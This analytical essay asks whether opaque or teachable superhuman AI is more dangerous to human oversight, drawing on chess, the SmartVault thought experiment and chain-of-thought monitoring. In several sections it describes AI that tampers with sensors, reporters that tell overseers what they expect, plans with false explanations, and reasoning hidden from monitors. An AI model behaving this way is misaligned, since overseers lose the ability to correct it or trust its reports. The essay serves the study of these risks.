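# Opaque and teachable superhuman AI: which is more dangerous?

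## What is the difference between opaque and teachable superiority?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform the best human experts at a growing number of tasks, including chess, Go, predicting the shapes of proteins and parts of mathematics. *Opaque superiority* is better-than-human performance whose basis no human expert can grasp, even with effort and help. With *teachable superiority*, human experts can learn the basis for the system's performance and then use it themselves. The literature has no settled names for these two cases. The difference matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI because it affects whether anybody can check and correct such a system, and how long its abilities remain exclusive to the machine and its owner.

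Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, and they provide examples of both opaque and teachable superiority. When only a few pieces remain, a program can look up the position in a database instead of judging it. The database lists every possible arrangement of those pieces and the result of perfect play from each. In the hardest position for rook and knight against two knights, White can force checkmate, but it takes 262 moves. The chess news site ChessBase, in *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, printed the first eight moves and invited readers to write down five candidates for the ninth. Only rook to h7 keeps the win, and every other move lets Black draw. Strong players have no explanation for this move that would help them find the tenth.

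The other example comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The AI company DeepMind, which made AlphaZero, published ten of its games in December 2017. AlphaZero often pushed its h-pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, all the way up to the opposing king, which left the king cramped. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Peter Heine Nielsen (2019), the grandmaster who headed the analytical team of then world champion Magnus Carlsen, describes a game from June 2019. Carlsen gave up a pawn and advanced his h-pawn on three successive moves. Nielsen judged the resulting position strategically won, although the opponent managed to draw. Carlsen said that year that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and he credited AlphaZero for part of the change.

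### A matter of degree

Both definitions describe a machine's ability relative to human experts. How opaque an ability is depends on who is trying to learn it, how long they have, and how much work somebody puts into explaining it.

A skill that seems opaque can later turn out to be teachable. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson computed all 1.9 million positions of queen against rook and found that the side with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win a won position. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recounts that leading players called this ending easy and then repeatedly failed to beat the database's defence. Walter Browne, several times champion of the United States, could not win the hardest position in 50 moves. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov tried it together, in a hurry, in a press room and also failed. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old guest at Friedel's house, failed against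 the computer one evening, but said at breakfast that he had worked out the method in bed, and went on to play the ending flawlessly. Anyone classifying the ending the night before would have called it opaque. This is only an anecdote, but it shows a weakness in the definition, because "no human expert can grasp it" can only describe the attempts made so far. ChessBase allowed that a few decades of intense work might make even the 262-move win intelligible. But that win may contain no idea to learn, only an enormous number of cases that happen to come out right.

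AlphaZero's h-pawn advances show how much depends on explanation. The paper published with the first ten games included a formula that, by Nielsen's account, taught chess players nothing. A year later DeepMind published 200 more games with some commentary, but players still had to do most of the interpreting themselves. In January 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, which has a chapter on the h-pawn. DeepMind had given them many more games and helped them test their guesses about why AlphaZero played as it did. Carlsen's game came about five months after the book and eighteen months after the first games. That interval is a rough measure of an *absorption rate*, the speed at which people learn new insights well enough to use them. Absorption was also uneven. Two months before that game, the same opponent had a chance to try the same kind of pawn advance against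 Carlsen but didn't, and neither the live commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned it.

More explanation does not always help, though. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues (2020) had people learn simple two-person games, some with the aid of a machine-learned theory. Learners given a theory did significantly better than people who taught themselves if the theory fell within what they call a cognitive window, roughly the amount of complexity a person can take in and apply, and significantly worse if it fell outside.

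The choice of learner matters just as much. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) propose calling a mind "familiar" or "strange" according to how closely it resembles ours, and they insist that anyone who uses these words should say who "we" are. Anyone who calls a result opaque should likewise say to whom, since a result that a dozen specialists can follow may be entirely opaque to the minister who has to act on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with blunders that few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain. If so, the labels "opaque" and "teachable" fit particular abilities rather than whole systems.

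### Verifiable, understandable, taught, taught widely

Discussions of whether people can "follow" an AI often conflate several questions. A result is *verifiable* if people can check that it is correct, even without understanding why. It is *understandable* if experts could come to understand why it is correct. It is *taught* once some people have learned it and can use it, and *taught widely* once that knowledge has spread well beyond the first learners. *Diffusion* is the spread of knowledge or capability from its first holder to others.

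People often verify results without understanding them. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish "verified" findings from "understood" ones, and their clearest examples come from mathematics. A computer can confirm each step of a proof that no human grasps, as it did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's AI, Claude, helped produce in November 2026. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a mathematician who accepts such a result is like someone relying on a trustworthy witness. Medicine had similar cases long before AI. Doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, though nobody can fully explain how.

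People can also understand an idea without being able to verify it, though this is less often noticed. In another 2019 game, Carlsen castled into open space, where his king had four free squares and his opponent's had two. AlphaZero's games suggest that such mobility is worth more than players used to think. Nielsen can explain the idea in a couple of sentences, but he concedes that it would be bold to call the plan better than the traditional one. No database covers positions with so many pieces on the board, so people fall back on the machine's track record. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) observes that players trust chess engines because the engines are plainly stronger, even when a move lies "too far past the human frontier" to make sense to them.

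In the 1980s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a way to distinguish machines that people can understand from machines that can teach them. He called a learning machine weak if it improves with data, strong if it also puts what it has learned into symbols that people can read, and ultra-strong if it makes people measurably better at the task. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) uses a stricter version, in which people must improve on problems they have not seen before, and by more than they would have by studying examples on their own.

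How many people learn from a superhuman AI is a separate question. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) taught new concepts from AlphaZero to only four grandmasters. In Go, many more people learned from AI. Players gained access to data on an AI's moves in 2017 and, as Scientific American reported, developed new strategies and made better decisions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) also links AlphaZero to more novelty in Go players' choices and a change in how chess professionals play.

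The table sets out the combinations that matter most, with an example from chess for each.

| Example | Can people verify it? | Can experts understand it? | Has anyone learned it? | Do many people know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engine's move in a crowded position that grandmasters cannot explain | Only by the engine's record | Not so far | No | No |
| Rook to h7 in the 262-move win | Yes | Not so far | No | No |
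| Queen against rook, the evening before Leko solved it | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No |
| The concepts shown to four grandmasters | Only by results | Yes | Yes | No |
| The march of the h-pawn | Only by results | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where opacity comes from

People can fail to understand a superhuman result because the idea is too hard, because they cannot see the reasoning, or because there is too much to read.

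Superiority is most fully opaque when an AI's ideas are too hard for humans to understand. Carter worries that AI systems will frame discoveries in concepts that do not map onto human ones. Heidari and Mohseni compare such discoveries with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof used a computer to check more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians came to accept it partly because humans had designed its overall strategy and could follow it. An AI's proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

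Hidden reasoning is different because the idea behind it may be simple. DeepMind's 2017 paper listed AlphaZero's preferred moves in one popular opening but stopped after the seventh, so Nielsen and his colleagues could only guess the eighth. DeepMind could have told them by printing one more line. A system may also reach an answer without writing down any steps, which leaves nothing to publish. And a *misaligned* system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, might conceal its reasons deliberately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to see what happens inside neural networks. That would help in all of these cases, but Carter points out that it would not settle whether people can understand the networks' output.

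When the problem is sheer volume, anyone who studied a given result might understand it, but nobody has time to study them all. Suppose that AI systems produce 1,000 verified findings a month and that the experts in a field can absorb 50. The share of findings that anyone understands then settles at 5%. If output doubles and the number of experts stays the same, the share falls towards 2.5%, even though no finding has become harder to understand. Heidari and Mohseni predict this decline wherever output grows faster than people's capacity to absorb it. Carter fears that useful discoveries will be lost in the backlog.

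The remedies have little in common. Disclosure helps with hidden reasoning. Having more readers, or a better way to choose what to read first, helps with volume. Neither does much for an idea that no one can understand. But the three problems look much the same to an overseer who has only a few hours to approve or reject an answer.

### The dangers and the two arguments

Understanding the dispute requires two terms from the study of AI risk. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising systems more capable than their overseers. In one method, debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder could be an AI, or the company or government that controls one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book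 about what might happen if machines greatly exceeded human intelligence.

Superhuman AI might do harm in at least three ways. First, a misaligned AI might act against human wishes and be capable enough to get its way. Second, a few people or organisations that own the AI might use its lead to seize control that others can no longer check, which is usually called *power concentration*. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey by a builder of early robot scientists, lists the concentration of scientific power among the risks of automating research. Third, many people might misuse the AI, since knowledge that reaches everyone also reaches those who want to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The same ability can pose all three dangers, to different degrees.

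No published work seems to compare opaque and teachable superiority in full. The arguments about them come from separate debates.

One argument holds that opaque superiority is worse because people cannot correct what they do not understand. If they cannot see why a system's answers are right, they can judge it only by its record, and a good record does not guarantee that the system will stay accurate on new kinds of problems or that it shares their aims. Heidari and Mohseni add that checks on accuracy and aims must not rely entirely on the system being checked, so for now they require humans who understand the work. Without such people, a mistake or a hostile aim could go unnoticed until it had caused harm.

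The other argument is that teachable superiority is safer because people can learn whatever the AI can teach, use it and pass it on to others. Each lesson that spreads reduces the advantage that the AI or its owner has over everyone else, and makes a decisive strategic advantage harder to reach or keep. Opaque abilities do not spread this way, so the lead they give stays with the AI and whoever controls it.

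## Why would competence that nobody understands escape human oversight?

The case against opaque superiority rests on four premises:

1. To correct an AI, people have to be able to judge its work.
2. To judge a piece of work, they need either a grasp of the reasons for it or a cheap test of whether it is any good.
3. Work that comes from opaque competence may offer neither.
4. If people reward such work during training anyway, they reward whatever looks good to the judge.

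If all four hold, people can no longer correct the AI on this work, and further training may widen the gap between how good the work looks and how good it is.

The first premise is fairly safe. People can switch a machine off without judging its work, but they need some way to tell when they should. The second premise depends heavily on the word "cheap". People can eventually judge most decisions by their results, but the results may come too late, or do too much damage, for anyone to correct the decision.

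The third premise is the weakest, because people can sometimes use a database, a proof checker or a statistical trial to confirm a result that nobody understands. So the argument applies only to opaque work that people also cannot test, and its defenders have to show that a lot of important work is like that. Good candidates are long-range plans and any task in which the AI could interfere with the evidence people would use to judge its work.

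### The diamond in the vault

The best-known example of such a task comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so an AI does it for them. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

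Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief. Another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. The owners could check on the diamond by looking at the screen, but that test stops working once the AI can find actions that make the footage misleading. More cameras would help. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, but they dislike a situation in which people must keep adding them to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

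Their alternative is to ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, then information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations. Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could reject the plan based on an honest "no", even if they never learned how the theft was supposed to work. A trustworthy answer would replace both understanding and testing in the second premise.

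Training the reporter to be honest is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, such as recordings in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

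Training cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *z* be the predictor's internal account of what is happening in the vault, and let *v* be what people can see, namely the footage and the list of actions. The direct translator computes *f*(*z*), where *f* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, *f* finds the diamond among those points and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator computes *h*(*v*), where *h* imitates human reasoning. On every training case, *f*(*z*) and *h*(*v*) both equal the answer people gave, so neither reporter makes errors for training to reduce. Their answers differ only when *z* includes something that *v* does not reveal, such as a theft that the footage misses. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human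 simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The example also shows that the fourth premise is a little too strong. If the judges never make a mistake, training does not favour looking good over being good, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would emerge. But suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while the human simulator copies every mistake and gets a perfect score, so training favours the simulator. Since real judges do make mistakes, the premise is more likely to hold in practice than in the idealised vault.

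One way to improve the judging is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits the ninth, and an onlooker who considers only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this onlooker gets the answer wrong and is penalized in training. But a reporter that imitates a person who checks all hundred flaws still does as well as the honest reporter, and it will miss any attack that relies on physics no human knows.

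A teachable AI could help by teaching people that physics. The more people know, the more cases they can label correctly, and the fewer cases remain in which an honest reporter would answer differently from an imitation of a human. Christiano and colleagues consider the best case for this remedy, in which AI assistants do science for people and describe the results honestly. They still see a gap, because learning from data may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which might cost far more to train if it also had to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A developer under competitive pressure would then be tempted to settle for the predictions.

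All this is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues chose a demanding standard for it. One researcher proposes a training method, another looks for any conceivable case in which it would fail, and a single plausible case is enough to reject the method, even if that case is unlikely. Their report therefore gives good reason to think that the methods it considers do not guarantee honest answers, but it does not show how often real systems would answer dishonestly. They saw little reason to think the problem insurmountable and hoped for significant progress within a year. When ARC published a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, its researchers were still looking for a way to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

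### Competing with systems that use uncheckable knowledge

Christiano and colleagues accept that refusing any plan that nobody understands would avoid the danger in the vault, but they doubt that everyone would keep refusing if such plans worked well.

Christiano had explained the reason for this worry in a 2020 essay about what he called inaccessible information. He counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that learned from checkable facts also gets it right without further help. Everything else is inaccessible. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking is inaccessible, even if a model predicts her words by keeping track of her thoughts. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics,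 where a model learns to predict the motion of the planets from a few hundred days of observations. People could check its forecasts against the sky, but they would have no comparable way to check an answer about how much Neptune weighs.

Christiano worries less about scientific theories than about intuition, because theories tend to be simple. An experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but be able to say little more than that such hunches have usually been right. An AI could have a huge number of hunches like this, far better than any person's, and its superiority would then be opaque.

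Christiano then argues that such knowledge gives a competitive advantage. In his example, a company that made every decision by running trials on quantities it can easily measure would use up whatever it did not measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, and regulators would turn against it. People who let their AIs pursue only checkable targets would be in a similar position. A rival system that planned with everything it knew could outcompete them and end up with much of the world's resources.

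The rival would not need good aims to succeed, either. People who want to use AI to help humanity flourish need to know whether a plan really does that, and they may have no way to tell. A dangerous system needs only a long-term goal that is easy to check. Christiano's example is the number of paperclips in the world. Paperclips are easy to count, and a system with the goal of making more would benefit from gaining influence.

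The argument is conditional, and Christiano neither estimates the size of the advantage nor settles whether anyone would build such a system. Companies already rely on experienced people to deal with what they cannot measure, so the handicap becomes serious only when machine intuition is much better than human intuition across the things that matter to a business or a government. If that happens, those who refuse to use opaque plans will be the first to be disadvantaged.

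### A commander with a plan nobody can follow

The downside is easiest to see in war. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, describes a military commander whose AI recommends a brilliant plan that no human can understand. Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, compare the commander to William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863, during the American Civil War. Sherman's superior, Ulysses S. Grant, wanted to capture Vicksburg by abandoning his supply lines and marching between two enemy forces. Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

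The comparison makes the AI look better than it should. Sherman understood Grant's plan well enough to see that the enemy might trap an army that had cut itself off, and he disagreed with Grant about whether the risk was worth taking. He also knew Grant and had no reason to wonder which side he was on. A commander given an incomprehensible plan by an AI can't assess its risks in this way, and doesn't know the AI as Sherman knew Grant.

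The premises fit this commander closely. Nobody on the staff can understand the reasons for the plan. Battle would test it, but only once, and people would die. Wargames avoid those deaths but show only how the plan does against a simulated enemy. The commander could ask the AI to explain itself, but Hill and Blair warn that the explanation may be plausible, comforting and false, like a parent's story about Santa Claus and the presents.

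The planner's proposals would depend heavily on what its developers rewarded. If they trained it only on officers' approval, it would be unlikely to propose a plan that looked reckless, because officers would have marked such plans down. A baffling plan is more likely to come from a system that learned by winning wargames. But that system might have learned to explain its plans by pleasing officers, and then the commander could get a superb plan with a worthless explanation, which would have the same fault as the human simulator's answers.

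Time pressure makes oversight harder. Chess players could learn AlphaZero's ideas at their own pace, but a commander may have only hours to decide whether to approve a plan, so even a plan that could be taught at a staff college could be opaque to the commander.

Hill and Blair think that commanders who reject such plans may lose to an enemy who accepts them. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Decisions slowed down while participants questioned the logic of an AI's recommendations. The study shows that scrutiny takes time, but not that the side that skips it wins, since acting faster doesn't fix a bad plan.

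They propose giving commanders a new test. Artillery units fire only when separate calculations of the aim agree within a set tolerance. Similarly, several independently developed AIs would work on a problem, and only plans on which they agreed would reach the commander. Disagreement would signal that people should step in. This challenges the third premise, since it offers a fairly easy way to test a plan that nobody understands. It should catch errors that the systems do not share, but it would be less effective against an error they all learned from the same flawed wargames.

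### Reasoning that leaves no text

Overseers who cannot judge an answer may still be able to read how the AI arrived at it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that this text gives people an unusual opportunity to notice when an AI intends to misbehave, but that the opportunity might not last.

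One threat to it comes from the fourth premise. If trainers penalise suspicious-looking reasoning, they may get models whose reasoning only looks innocent. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company tries to avoid this by rewarding the outcome of the reasoning without rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to hide the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure.

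Even untouched reasoning is useful for monitoring only if models need to write it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. By one measure, described in ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out its working, problems that would take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for models tested earlier. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

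*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how several stages of a model's development affect its ability to reason without written steps and to control what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps if they have lower perplexity after pretraining, which means they have learned to predict text better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward good outcomes, and training on text that other models wrote can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

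draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated. If the link is causal, developers do not have to want hidden reasoning in order to get it, since it comes with the improvement in prediction that they are already pursuing. What OpenAI says about Astra fits this. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, the company said that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, but that nobody had intended this.

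A problem that a good student can solve in 40 minutes is within human understanding. A system could therefore be excellent at teaching mathematics and still produce nothing for its overseers to read while it works.

### Good aims and true lessons

The four premises lead to a loss of oversight but not necessarily to harm, because an opaque system may have good aims. If the SmartVault's AI really is trying to protect the diamond and is good at it, its actions keep the diamond safe, and the owners lose nothing by not understanding them.

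That objection is fair, but it doesn't help an owner who has to decide whether to trust the system. Suppose the developers think there is a 90% chance that its aims are good, or odds of 9 to 1. If a system with bad aims would behave perfectly wherever people could check, a thousand good results are equally likely whether its aims are good or bad, and the odds remain 9 to 1. The record would be evidence of good aims if bad systems sometimes slipped. If a bad system slipped on average once in a thousand checked tasks, it would still have about a 37% chance of completing a thousand without a slip. A clean record would then raise the odds to about 24 to 1, or 96%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the system controls.

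Current models seem to be in roughly this position. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on reading models' reasoning. He distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to do the task in front of it, from *value alignment*, whether it holds to good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment is much harder to confirm because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. Pachocki thinks that, for now, being able to test whether alignment methods have worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

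A teachable system has this problem too, because an AI can teach people true facts about the world while hiding its aims. For example, an AI might show a hospital's doctors a better way to read scans. They could learn the method, use it without the machine and confirm it against later biopsies, and still learn nothing about what the AI would do if the hospital put it in charge of the computer network. Chess makes this easy to overlook because everybody knows that AlphaZero plays to win, so players who learned its ideas had no hidden aims to worry about.

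*Eliciting latent knowledge* has the same limit by design. Its questions are about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, not what the AI is "trying" to do. Christiano and colleagues argue that truthful answers to such narrow questions may be enough to use AI safely. If people learn about every theft in advance, they can reject the plan whatever its motive. Teaching can protect them in a similar way, since someone who has learned how a fault in the vault's electronics works can recognise a plan that exploits it without knowing anything about the AI's aims.

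What people learn about a subject may also help them understand the machine. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small neural network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Researchers who examined its inner workings found that it had turned addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognise this only because they already knew the mathematics. Park stresses that this was a toy model, far smaller than today's leading systems, so it is weak evidence that anyone could decode those. Still, people who had learned an AI's ideas would have a better chance of recognising them inside its network.

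However, the lessons could be selective. An AI with bad aims might teach people everything it knew about the vault except the one flaw it planned to exploit. Every lesson would pass every check, and the owners would have good reason to think they understood their vault.

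## Can people check results they do not understand?

The argument against opaque superiority applies only to work that people can neither understand nor easily test. People can test some opaque work very well. A computer can check every line of a proof, a reviewer can check a few details at random, and anyone can count how often a system has been right. Some of these methods justify much more trust than others.

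### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose only factors are one and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, the distribution of primes never strays too far from that prediction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

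Lean is a tool for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes these as proofs checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. They have far too many steps for a person to check, so a computer does it. The computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, which it can do without understanding the idea behind the proof.

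Yates notes that mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance. This time they needed a day. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena: whether the statement in Lean matches the theorem that mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether the proof is valid.

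The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the easy part to check. It was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and experts had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The programs worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

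The checks did not require anyone to trust Claude, and an AI that wanted to deceive mathematicians would have faced the same ones. But the mathematicians learned nothing about prime numbers from them. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Some of this opacity was a choice. Alpöge made the proof harder to follow by publishing it untrimmed and without a paper explaining it in ordinary mathematical language. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that the number was a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge bet that most of the material was unnecessary. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) recounts that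 he also called his code full of junk, while pointing out that it compiles.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic soon used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, McBurnett reports. Within ten days of the announcement, the proof had shrunk to less than 2% of its original length, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a 265-page exposition that AI systems wrote at his direction. An assessment on 21 November of how opaque the result was would therefore have covered only a first draft.

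The shorter proof may still be hard to follow because it draws on so many fields of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 of them, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. These numbers are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and the sorting was automatic. But very few people know a dozen fields well enough to follow such an argument alone, even if a specialist could follow each step.

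### Is a checked proof good enough?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. A mathematician can in principle check an ordinary proof without taking anyone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman raises a similar worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean but says that this is "basically an appeal to authority".

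They are right that a certificate from Lean leaves something out, because someone who knows why a theorem is true can often see what else must be true. But an overseer mainly needs to know whether the result is reliable, and this one is. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those theorems now hold without that assumption, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof to establish this.

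The authority Friedman has in mind is also unusually open, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check. However, when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, so he was not fully independent of the company whose work he was checking.

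An argument that mathematicians can read may still be wrong. Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, had written a 940-page manuscript that was meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, it was far from ready. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. By contrast, mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's argument before they could read it.

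### Proving the right thing

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false, although it still compiles.

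People would soon notice this slip, because no proof of a false statement would compile. Accidentally making a theorem too easy is worse. If a definition describes objects that cannot exist, then every claim about all such objects is true, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

Often the problem is that the code proves less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who read that a paper came with checked code could easily think the check covered the whole paper.

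Some statements are also so long that they are hard to check. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is good evidence against an honest mistake but much weaker evidence against deliberate deception, because a deceptive prover could choose definitions it can satisfy.

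Software has the same weakness. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project derived formal specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

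A proof of 180 million lines is too long for anyone to read, but nobody has to read it. However, the proof guarantees only what the specification covers. A library that secretly sent every password to a stranger could still meet a specification that only rules out crashes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

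Specifying a correct result is tricky even for a program that sorts a list. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, a program that deletes everything and returns an empty list meets it. Programmers can fix this by adding one line that requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how many lines it would take to specify a good school system, or whether people would agree on them.

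### Checking a few details at random

People can sometimes test a claim without a complete proof. Computer scientists study *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier tests a strong prover's claim by asking for checkable details. Suppose Ana says two colas taste different, but Ben can't tell them apart. Ben secretly tosses a coin to decide which one to pour, then asks Ana to name it. If the colas tasted the same to her, she would be right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident there is a difference, though he still doesn't know what it is.

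*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to a person reviewing the work of a large language model (LLM). In its main example, an LLM claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first turns the claim into a complete list of requirements, for example that no two sessions with the same speaker overlap. In each round she picks a requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She accepts the schedule once enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first.

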